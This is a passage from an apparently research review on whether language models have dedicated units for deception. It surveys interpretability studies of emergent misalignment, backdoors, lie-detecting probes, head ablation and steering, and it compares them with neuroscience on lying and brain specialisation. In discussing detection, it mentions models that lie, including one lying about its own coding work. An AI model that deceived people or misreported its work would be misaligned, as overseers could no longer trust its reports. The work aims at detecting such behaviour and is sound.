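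In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they picked the five attention heads that did the most to move the original model's activations in a misaligned direction. Three of the five were the same in all three copies.

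They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and the last column averages ten random sets. The answers did not become less coherent. This is good evidence that a few heads can strongly affect a broad change in behaviour, although the final test used only nine prompts. Some misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy, so other parts of the model must contribute.

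Shone and Dunlap compared retrained models with the originals, neuron by neuron. They examined emergent misalignment, backdoors (bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They found the neurons behind the trained behaviour and report that the training reused functions these neurons already had. If so, a model can learn to misbehave without gaining neurons specifically for misbehaviour.

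The researchers also steered models with the output vectors of single neurons, which they or an AI agent chose using descriptions of the neurons and the texts and words associated with them. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, and it needed no labelled examples. Neurons are therefore useful for controlling a behaviour whether or not the model normally uses them to produce it.

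Steering is a particularly poor guide to what a unit represents. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A direction that makes a model honest at one strength may therefore do something unrelated at another.

### Necessary parts that are not specific

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how removing parts can mislead in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the chip used in early video game machines, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nearly half the transistors made no difference when removed, and nearly half stopped all three games, but some of the others stopped only one game.

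A transistor does something very simple, such as helping to add two bits, and one game may use an operation that the other two don't. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude from this that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. The experiment used the other two games as controls, but two were far too few.

Tests of lying need a wider range of comparison tasks, especially ones that have something in common with lying, such as writing fiction, playing a character, keeping a secret with permission, arguing for an assigned side and giving a deliberately silly answer. A multiple-choice exam involves none of these, so a set of heads that is essential to all of them could still appear to be specific to lying if the exam is the only comparison.

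*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons most important for a model's safety were largely the same as those most important for its helpfulness, while the neurons for reasoning were different. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern associated with helpfulness made the model less safe, and activating them in the pattern associated with safety made it less helpful. Someone who tested only safety and reasoning would have concluded that these neurons were specific to safety.

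### Random units and searches that find too much

Comparing the selected units with random ones tests whether the choice of units matters, but this test is fairly easy to pass. Tigges and colleagues found that most neuron activations matter little to a model's predictions, so removing random neurons will usually do very little. A harder test would compare the selected units with others that are just as active, or whose removal does as much overall damage to the model's predictions.

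A search also exaggerates the effect of whatever it finds, as with the best of the 16 deception probes. If none of 1,024 heads affected lying, and chance changed each measurement by about 2 percentage points, the best head would still appear to reduce lying by about 6 points. Chance can't explain a fall from above 90% to below 10%, but a greedy search can select heads that matter mainly for the questions and wording it used.

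Testing the heads on new prompts can partly show whether their effect is limited to the kind of prompt used to select them. Merrill and Srivastava required that removing each set of heads reduce the deceptive sentences' average token probability by at least 50% on the examples used for selection. On new examples from the same card game, removing the weakest set reduced it by 45.5%. New kinds of lie are a better test than new examples of the same kind. If heads were chosen using instructed lies about capitals, removing them should also reduce unprompted lies, flattery, and omissions intended to mislead. If it doesn't, the heads may be specific to one kind of prompt.

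### When other parts take over

Removal can also make an important unit look unimportant. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they switched off the attention heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, other heads that had done little took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found that whole layers can compensate for each other in a similar way, and named this the Hydra effect.

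A model that keeps lying after researchers remove some units may still have lost the ones it normally uses to lie. They can check which other units become more influential, then remove those too. They may have to repeat this many times. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several paths, and a lie that draws on several facts would involve even more.

If a model has backups for lying, removing the attention heads it normally uses to lie would not prevent any lies. Knowing which heads those are would therefore be of little use to an engineer, although monitoring them could still reveal lies.

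### Finding information and changing behaviour

The best place to detect something in a network may not be the best place to change it. Earlier researchers had located facts in language models by corrupting the prompt, restoring the original activity one layer at a time and seeing which layers brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights in those layers to change the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that a layer's score on the restoration test predicted almost nothing about how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring the activity had done little to bring back the right answer.

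Similarly, Huan and colleagues found the clearest signs of lying in Llama from layer 15 onwards, but they steered the model in layers 10 to 15, where they think the lie takes shape. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt told the model to lie. A probe that works best in layer 25 may be detecting a lie that earlier layers have already produced, so removing what it detects could be too late to prevent it.

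Even if removing units stops a model from lying, the model may still be able to lie. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The same could happen with lying if the removal only blocks the usual route from a prompt to a lie. Before researchers conclude that a model has lost the ability to deceive, they should try to bring it back with new prompts and a little extra training.

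## Whether the brain has a region for deception

The brain's areas for faces and language inspired the search for deception units in networks. Deception is very different from faces and language, so the analogy is much stronger if the brain has an area for deception too. Since 2001, neuroscientists have been scanning people while they lie, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on this question.

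### Regions found in nearly everyone

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises when nearby neurons are more active. The scanner records these changes in small cubes of brain called voxels, usually two or three millimetres wide. Some brain regions show up reliably in these scans. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-minute scan that locates 14 of them. People watch videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and letter strings while they listen to stories, arithmetic problems and nonsense speech. The researchers chose each region's voxels using some runs of the scan and measured the region's response in the others, so voxels that stood out by chance would not have inflated the result.

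These regions respond to faces, places, bodies, written words, objects, speech sounds, language and other people's thoughts. They also include the "multiple demand" system, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active in many kinds of difficult tasks.

The closest thing to a deception region on this list is the region for thinking about other people's thoughts, in the right temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear. It responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. In one false-belief story, William braids a horse's mane while its owner, Laura, is away at camp, and she comes home with a false belief about the mane, though nobody has deceived her. The region therefore responds to false beliefs whether or not anyone has lied.

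Patients who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage confirm that people need some of these regions. The regions' boundaries are less certain. In 1861 Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the area named after him is specific to language. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analysed each person's scan separately and found that the area contains patches that are quite specific to language next to patches that respond to many kinds of task.

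The wider dispute is older than Broca. Around 1800 Franz Joseph Gall divided the brain into 27 "organs", including one for cunning, and tried to judge their sizes from bumps on the skull, which turned out to be meaningless. In the first half of the twentieth century, Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex and found that their memory for a maze depended on how much he removed and hardly at all on where. He concluded that memory is spread throughout the cortex. Studies of patients, and later brain scans, revived a more modest form of localisation, and its critics have moderated their claims too. For example, *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness associated with facets of cognitive abilities?* accepts that the face area responds especially strongly to faces, but notes that other research has linked it to objects in which a person is an expert. It argues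 that most parts of the brain serve several functions, and that specific abilities come from networks that form briefly for each task.

### What scans of people lying have in common

*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many deception experiments and found seven consistently active regions: the insula, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and the left superior frontal gyrus. A 2014 meta-analysis by Lisofsky and colleagues, limited to deception in social situations, also pointed to the anterior cingulate cortex.

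Many of these areas are also active when nobody is deceiving anyone. In an interference task, a person has to override a habitual response, for example by naming the ink colour of the word "red" when printed in blue. *Neural processes underlying self- and other-related lies* (Ganis, Morris and Kosslyn, 2009) reports that a network of cingulate, insular and prefrontal areas that limits performance on such tasks is also involved in lying, whether about oneself or someone else. This makes sense, because the true answer usually comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it.

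The right temporo-parietal junction is not specific to social thinking either. *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes* (Igelström, Webb and colleagues, 2016) compared five tasks involving social reasoning, attention or memory. One part of the junction was active in all five, while other parts were more specific. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) used high-resolution scans to separate a region for thinking about other people's thoughts from a neighbouring one for shifting attention to something unexpected. An ordinary scan can easily confuse these two regions.

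### Reasoning backwards from a region

The anterior cingulate is active both when people lie and when they experience mental conflict, but this overlap doesn't prove that lying involves conflict. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region reverse inference. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) explains that such an inference is strictly valid only if the region is active in that process and no other. Otherwise, the activity is evidence for the process, and its strength depends on how selective the region is.

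Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Suppose you think there is an even chance that a task involves language, and then learn that Broca's area was active. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to

0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69

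A starting estimate of 10% would rise only to 20%. For the same reason, most of a selective unit's alarms were false when lies were rare.

These figures are for a cube of brain 20 mm wide, where activity was 2.3 times as likely in language tasks as in others. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. The patches that Fedorenko and colleagues found probably explain part of this difference, since a large cube includes both kinds of patch.

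*When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that dismissing all reverse inference is too pessimistic, but gives inferences from anterior cingulate activity as a classic failure. Many papers treated activity there as a sign of mental conflict, until it became clear that physical or mental effort alone can produce it. Activity in a liar's anterior cingulate may therefore show only that lying takes effort.

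### Deceiving someone by telling the truth

People can deceive without saying anything false, so a brain region for deception should also be active in those cases. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (Volz, Vogeley and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a two-player game. In each of 90 rounds, a sender in a brain scanner saw how much money each player would get from two options, blue and red. The sender then claimed that one of them would pay the receiver more. The receiver, who could not see the amounts, chose an option.

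After each message, the sender predicted which option the receiver would pick. Some senders told the truth but expected the receiver to think it was a lie and choose the other option. Volz and colleagues call this sophisticated deception. When the players' interests conflicted, it accounted for 59% of the true messages.

Both kinds of deception took longer than sending a true message and expecting the receiver to believe it (about 2.6 seconds rather than 2.45). Both also produced more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, in the precuneus and cuneus at the back of the brain, and near the front of the right frontal lobe. The anterior cingulate was more active only for plain lies.

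Volz and colleagues conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the message is true. But this activity may not be specific to deception. They attribute the activity in the temporo-parietal junction to working out what the receiver will think, which an honest negotiator also has to do. A direct comparison supports this explanation, since sophisticated deception, which requires a sender to think harder about the receiver, produced more activity in parts of the junction than plain lies did.

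The payoffs could also explain some of the difference. Senders sent false messages in 61% of the rounds where interests conflicted but only about 25% of the others, so difficult choices were more common in the deceptive rounds. A later study, *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (2020), controlled for the size of the reward and found the opposite pattern in the right temporo-parietal junction, with more activity when people told the truth than when they lied. The two games differ in other ways too, but a region reserved for deception should not be less active when people deceive.

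### A lie detector that also detected selfishness

A detector that uses the whole brain could succeed even if no single region were specific to deception. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) built one and checked what it was detecting. They used scans of 33 people who played two games with the same payoffs. In the deception game, the sender's message was either true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, the sender could only state a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". Senders could be equally selfish in both games but could lie only in the deception game.

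The researchers trained the detector on 32 of the 33 people who played the deception game. They then gave it two images of the remaining person's average brain activity, one from deceptive choices and one from honest choices. They repeated this for each person, and the detector identified the deceptive image for 26 of the 33 (78.8%). On the control game, it distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 of the 33 (69.7%). The difference of three people is not statistically significant. Much of the detector's apparent success at detecting lies therefore came from detecting selfishness, or something else the two games had in common, such as weighing up the money.

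The detector was also much worse at judging single choices. Its AUROC was 0.566 for deception and 0.554 for selfishness.

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the part of the detector that responded to selfishness. The detector gives every voxel a weight, and these weights form a vector b. Let c be the vector that describes how each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

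b′ = b − λ (b · c / c · c) c

When λ is 1, b′ is at right angles to c. The researchers adjusted λ until the detector did no better than chance on the control game. Its AUROC for single choices in the deception game barely changed, at 0.560. The adjusted detector could also distinguish deceptive choices from merely selfish ones, which the original could not, but with an AUROC of only 0.533. There seems to be a signal more specific to deception, but it is very weak.

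Deleting the voxels that responded most to selfishness worked much less well, because many of them also carried information about deception. Polysemantic neurons pose a similar problem, and Lee and colleagues used a similar solution, removing a direction and keeping the voxels.

Lee and colleagues also applied the correction to small areas separately. Activity in part of the visual cortex predicted deception well before the correction but not after it. Activity in the superior frontal gyrus and part of the anterior cingulate still did. They warn that this doesn't show the remaining processes are unique to deception, because lying may require more self-control or more attention to the impression one is making than stating a selfish preference does.

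Brain damage would provide better evidence than scans. The strongest evidence for a deception region would be a patient who could no longer lie but could still plan, keep secrets and understand what other people believe. In the best-known study of this kind, from 2014, Lusha Zhu and colleagues tested patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that scans often link to deception. In games that set honesty against self-interest, concern for honesty influenced these patients less than it influenced other people. When honesty wasn't at stake, the damage did not affect their choices. If this area were reserved for deception, we would instead expect damage to make people more honest.

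Together, the scans and this lesion study give little support to a "Deceptive Area". They fit better with the view that deception draws on several general abilities, including self-control and reasoning about other minds.

### Cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston

Each voxel in a brain scan contains a very large number of neurons, so a scan could miss neurons for deception if they were scattered among others. Researchers can record single neurons in some people with severe epilepsy, because surgeons implant electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures start.

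*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) used such recordings to study the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. One neuron fired in response to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Some neurons that responded to pictures of a person also fired when that person's name appeared on the screen. Other studies found that such "concept cells" can also fire when the patient hears the name or imagines the picture.

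A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to your grandmother and nothing else. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the idea dates from the 1960s. The Aniston neuron was less selective than that. The same review reports that it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Other cells responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, or to both the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

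*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons represent any given concept, and that each neuron represents between 50 and 150 concepts. Both estimates are upper limits. Patients were shown pictures of people and places that mattered to them, which tend to activate more cells. Each session also used only about 100 pictures, so a cell that responded to any of them seemed to respond to at least 1% of all concepts. The pictures probably included none that would make the most selective cells fire.

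A calculation also counts against having one neuron per concept. Rey and colleagues recorded 457 cells, or small groups of cells that they couldn't tell apart, in four patients. Forty-five of them responded to at least one picture. If each of the 100 pictures had only its own neuron among the billion, the chance of finding even one of those neurons in 457 random recordings would be about 1 in 22,000.

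Some of the disagreement about grandmother cells is over the definition. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) treats them as a failed idea that gave way to sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each concept. A commentary on the paper replies that any cell whose activity has a meaning of its own is a grandmother cell, whatever we call it. The deception hypothesis depends less on the definition than on how many concepts each cell responds to and how many cells represent each concept. A cell that also responded to dozens of other concepts would be a poor detector of deception, and if several hundred thousand cells represented deception, removing one would hardly affect the concept.

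Concept cells are also a poor model for a brain area devoted to one concept, because neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things. The same electrode picked up one cell that responded to Vladimir Putin and another that responded to the Taj Mahal. Like a direction in a network, the cells for a concept therefore have no single location that a scanner could find or a surgeon could remove.

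These experiments could hardly have found a cell for deception, because the pictures were of people, animals and landmarks. Rey and colleagues think concept cells are mainly for forming and recalling memories, so if a deception cell exists, it is more likely to help someone remember a deception than to help them lie.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task, because it tested so many voxels that some passed by chance. If researchers test 50,000 voxels and accept any result that chance alone would produce one time in a thousand, about 50 voxels will pass even if none respond to the task. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests solves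 the problem.

This is a reason to be cautious about small effects in scans of deception. In the experiment by Volz and colleagues, the main cluster in the right temporo-parietal junction covered 4 to 24 voxels, depending on which kinds of deception they compared with honesty. They used a Bayesian method, which they argue needs no correction for multiple tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain.

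In their own experiment, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

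This can happen because a random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which. The probes' accuracy was therefore not good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, although BERT may still have done so.

Other properties gave clearer results. When Méloux and colleagues trained probes to recognise parts of speech, the probes did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. They also tested whether a small language model represents where places are. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude using only the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them. Probes did better on the trained model's last layers than on randomised layers, so the model had learned something more about geography, but much less than the overall score implied.

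They recommend a simple test. Apply the same method to B randomised networks, count the number r on which it does at least as well as on the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Researchers could check a lie-detecting probe by running transcripts of a model's lies and honest answers through a randomised copy of the model and training the same kind of probe on the copy's activations. If the new probe did almost as well as the original, the original was probably relying on the words in the transcripts. Al Zami and colleagues compared a probe with random directions, which is a different test because those directions are in the trained model's activations.

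Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and randomised networks can't solve it. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to make it lie. One team switches off everything except the first mechanism, finds that the model still lies, and reports that it has found the circuit for lying. Another team does the same with the second. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour and contain nothing unnecessary, yet they may have no parts in common. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for further interventions to distinguish between them.

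## Why specialisation arises, and whether the causes carry over to networks

An artificial network could have a unit for deception even if the brain has no region for it, because different pressures shape the two. Neuroscientists have proposed several reasons why parts of the brain specialise. Firing uses energy, long connections require more resources, evolution and development favour some arrangements over others, and tasks that share neurons can interfere with each other. Only some of these pressures act on a language model, though researchers have added others in experiments.

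### The energy cost of firing

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, much of it for signalling between neurons. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for fewer than 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once. If each kind of task has its own neurons, the brain can stay within this limit by keeping the other neurons quiet.

Saving energy would explain why few neurons are active at a time, but not why related tasks use the same ones. A brain that used a random 1% of its neurons for each sum and each conversation would save just as much energy without any specialisation.

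The loss used to train a standard transformer depends only on the model's predictions, so it doesn't penalise a neuron for firing itself, even on every token. Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for broad domains in models trained this way. They conclude that specialisation doesn't require an energy budget, which follows if their measurements are right.

Mixture-of-experts models do have something like an energy budget, because the router sends each token to only a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether this makes neurons more specialised. The study trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, using 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, probes using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using 64, while single-neuron probes in dense models did much worse. The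 difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token.

The comparison gives the mixture-of-experts models an advantage, though. The researchers reported the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances per layer, while a dense model had one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

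### Why a transformer has no regions

The usual explanation for why specialised neurons sit next to each other is wiring, as saving energy alone wouldn't group them. Long connections take up space in the skull, use energy and delay signals, so it helps to keep neurons that work together close together.

Every neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer reads from the same residual stream and writes back to it, so the connections do not differ in length. A neuron's position in the layer is only an index, and swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged.

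Take a layer with two neurons, A and B, whose function f replaces negative numbers with zero, and let x = (3, 1).

| Neuron | Reads with w | Activation f(w · x) | Writes with v | Adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | (1, −1) | (4, −4) |

The layer adds (0, 6) + (4, −4) = (4, 2). Swapping the order of A and B doesn't change the sum, as long as each neuron's weights move together. If the neurons exchanged only the vectors they read with, the layer would add 4 × (0, 2) + 3 × (1, −1) = (3, 5).

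For a whole layer, let the rows of W be the vectors that the neurons read with, and the columns of V the vectors they write with. If the matrix P reorders the neurons, then

(VPᵀ) f(PWx) = VPᵀP f(Wx) = V f(Wx)

The first step works because f treats each neuron separately, and the second because Pᵀ undoes the reordering.

The number of ways to order the neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B has more than 115,000 digits. Every ordering gives the same model, so nothing in training favours one that puts the neurons for fraud side by side. Layers can't be reordered this way because each one works on the output of earlier ones, so depth is the only kind of location a transformer has.

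A voxel in a brain scan is informative when the neurons inside it behave alike, but averaging a block of consecutive neurons in a transformer would mostly mix unrelated signals. The brain-scan proposal on LessWrong avoids this by recording each neuron separately, so its "Deceptive Areas" could only be lists of neurons rather than regions.

### Adding a cost for distance

Researchers can give a network a layout and train it to respect distance. They call such models topographic. Early ones handled only one kind of input, such as images or, in the case of TopoLM (2025), text. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built one called Topo-Omni that handles video, sound and text. They started from an existing model, gave its units fixed positions on a flat sheet, and trained it further to minimise

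L = L_task + α L_spatial

The first term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. The second is small when nearby units respond similarly and distant ones don't, and α sets its weight. The second term stands in for a penalty on wiring, assuming that units with similar responses need to be connected.

The sheet developed clusters for faces, scenes, speech, language and several other categories, although the training used no category labels or brain data. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part, the model almost entirely stopped recognising faces but could still recognise most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely affected face recognition. The layout did not lower the model's score on a test that combines images, sound and text, where Topo-Omni scored 43.78% and the original model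 scored 43.35%.

The penalty makes some clustering almost inevitable, so the more interesting finding is which clusters appeared. A copy trained without the penalty matched the response patterns of human visual areas about as well, so the penalty probably just gathered units that were already selective. If the brain is similar, wiring explains why neurons for faces are grouped in one area, but not why they exist.

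The cluster closest to deception was the one for theory of mind, and it was only weakly selective. Its units responded 0.15 standard deviations more to questions about false beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs. Units in the language cluster responded 1.39 standard deviations more to sentences than to non-words.

The team also used Topo-Omni to search for clusters that nobody had described in people. It found candidate clusters for animals and natural landscapes, and existing scans of people watching videos supported both. The same search could use scenes of people lying, but a cluster that responds to watching lies might not be involved in telling them.

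### Evolution and development

Some of the brain's layout seems to be innate. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that the face area responds when people blind from birth touch 3D-printed faces. But learning can also produce a specialised region. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading region to have evolved, yet literate people have one in roughly the same place from person to person. The layout is also flexible. Han and colleagues note that children who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop nearly normal abilities with the other.

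A language model inherits much less than a brain does, since engineers choose its architecture but its weights start out random. The brain's reading region suggests that a model could still develop specialised units with enough practice at a task. But there is little sign of a brain region for deception, even though evolution had far longer to produce one than to produce a region for reading. The nature of the task may therefore matter more than the time available.

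Early experience affects how later experience changes the brain. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to small language models. They copied each block four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which a label on each sentence determined which expert processed it. They then trained a router to choose between the experts. The early division between experts largely survived the final stage, in which they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels.

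Removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. The models did at least as well as comparable ones on reasoning tests, but their four copies of each block need far more memory. The theory-of-mind localizer described earlier had trouble here too, and did not reliably identify the social expert. The first version of the paper also reports that removing the world-knowledge expert significantly lowered scores on one set of social tasks.

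### Interference between tasks

The remaining cause is interference, which Han and colleagues think may be enough to produce specialisation by itself. In their example, a model predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may have to narrow down the suspects by logic, work out their motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while parsing the sentence. If the same neurons did all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up.

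Sharing neurons can also cause trouble during learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. A formula shows when this happens. If a network takes a small training step on task A, the loss on task B changes by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

where η is the size of the step, and g_A and g_B are the gradients, which list how each task's loss changes with each weight. When the two tasks depend on separate weights, the product is zero and B is unaffected. When they share weights and need to change them in opposite directions, the product is negative and B gets worse. For example, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−1, 2) and a step of 0.1, the loss on B rises by about 0.1.

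The product can also be positive, in which case training on A improves performance on B. Interference therefore favours separating only the tasks that conflict.

The argument is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not measure interference. Ruling out energy as a necessary cause doesn't show what the actual cause is. A direct test would be to train two identical models on the same material, with logic, motives and physics mixed together in each document for the first model and kept in separate documents for the second. If the need to process these subjects together drives specialisation, the first model should divide its neurons more sharply.

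Concepts that share neurons can also stay distinct by having separate directions, so interference during processing is not necessarily a reason for separate neurons.

### What interference predicts for deception

Deception draws on language, factual knowledge and a model of the listener. The interference argument predicts that a network will keep these abilities apart from one another, but it doesn't predict extra neurons for tasks that combine them, such as deceiving someone or writing a detective novel.

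An honest landlord and a lying one can both tell a tenant that the roof doesn't leak. They need the same grammar, knowledge of roofs and understanding of what the tenant wants to hear, so training on either case would mostly help with the other. The cases conflict only over whether to say what the speaker believes. Interference might therefore favour a small unit that controls this choice, while everything else the liar needs stays shared with honest speech. The 12 attention heads in Llama that affect lying could be such a unit, but they could equally well be carrying the instruction to lie.

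A conflict could also arise late in training, when developers reward a model for honesty but still want it to write convincing liars in fiction. Separate units would protect both skills, but the most helpful units would separate speaking as the assistant from writing a character. Such units would not distinguish the assistant's own lies from its honest answers.

### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models are an obvious place to look for a division of labour, because their feed-forward layers consist of separate parts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by which experts the router favoured in an ordinary model of this kind. The resulting groups were rather mundane, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

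Herbst and colleagues instead looked at the texts on which each expert had the largest effect. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes abbreviations from role-playing games. They also found an expert for legal and patent documents, which is closer to a whole subject area, but most experts were narrower. Neither study suggests that a whole faculty, such as social reasoning, normally gets its own expert.

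Larger groups of experts might still serve one ability. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. Before removing anything, they chose 16 experts for each of six areas: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. A group counted as a module if it mattered more to its own area than random groups of 16 did, and if removing it damaged any other area of the same kind at most a third as much as its own.

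Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among) from 8.2 to 49. The Spanish group only just met the standard on one set of texts, and failed a stricter version that allowed for sampling error. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a set of only 25 mathematics problems, but also by 11 points on a general test.

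Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code share methods of reasoning. Deception has no script or vocabulary of its own, so on this account it should behave more like mathematics. They did not test any group of experts related to safety and studied only one model in detail.

Wang and colleagues showed that a simple rule in training can change what experts specialise in. Their model, EMO, routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. The groups that formed covered subjects such as health, American politics and film reviews, and some covered spam and gambling. With only a quarter of its experts, chosen to suit the subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on tests of knowledge, while a standard model lost more than 10. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below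 the standard model on four of five sets of tests.

Experts for spam are about as close as these models come to experts for fraud, but they specialise in a kind of document. A model that lies about its own work while writing code would presumably use the experts for code. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring for mismatches, such as a mathematics answer that strongly activates experts for creative writing. That might catch some fabrication without an expert for deception.

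### Reserving units by design

Developers could also try to build reserved units deliberately, for example by limiting how many connections a network has. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes small language models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. Each neuron in these models can read from and write to only a few places, so the model has less opportunity to spread a computation over many neurons.

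Circuits in models trained with sparse weights were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. To close a quotation in computer code, for instance, one model used a neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers explained only very simple behaviours. Developers also can't use sparse weights to choose which concepts get their own neurons.

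In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing limits which parts of the network each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, usually 0 for some parts of the network and 1 for the rest. The whole network still contributes to each prediction, but only the chosen part learns from the example.

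In one experiment, researchers let a model learn to predict the word "California" only through a single dimension of the residual stream in most of its layers. After training, adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted where the model learned those words. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network has learned something useful for related words, there is less need for the rest to learn it. Because of absorption, developers don't have to label every relevant example, but the unit will represent more than the concept they chose.

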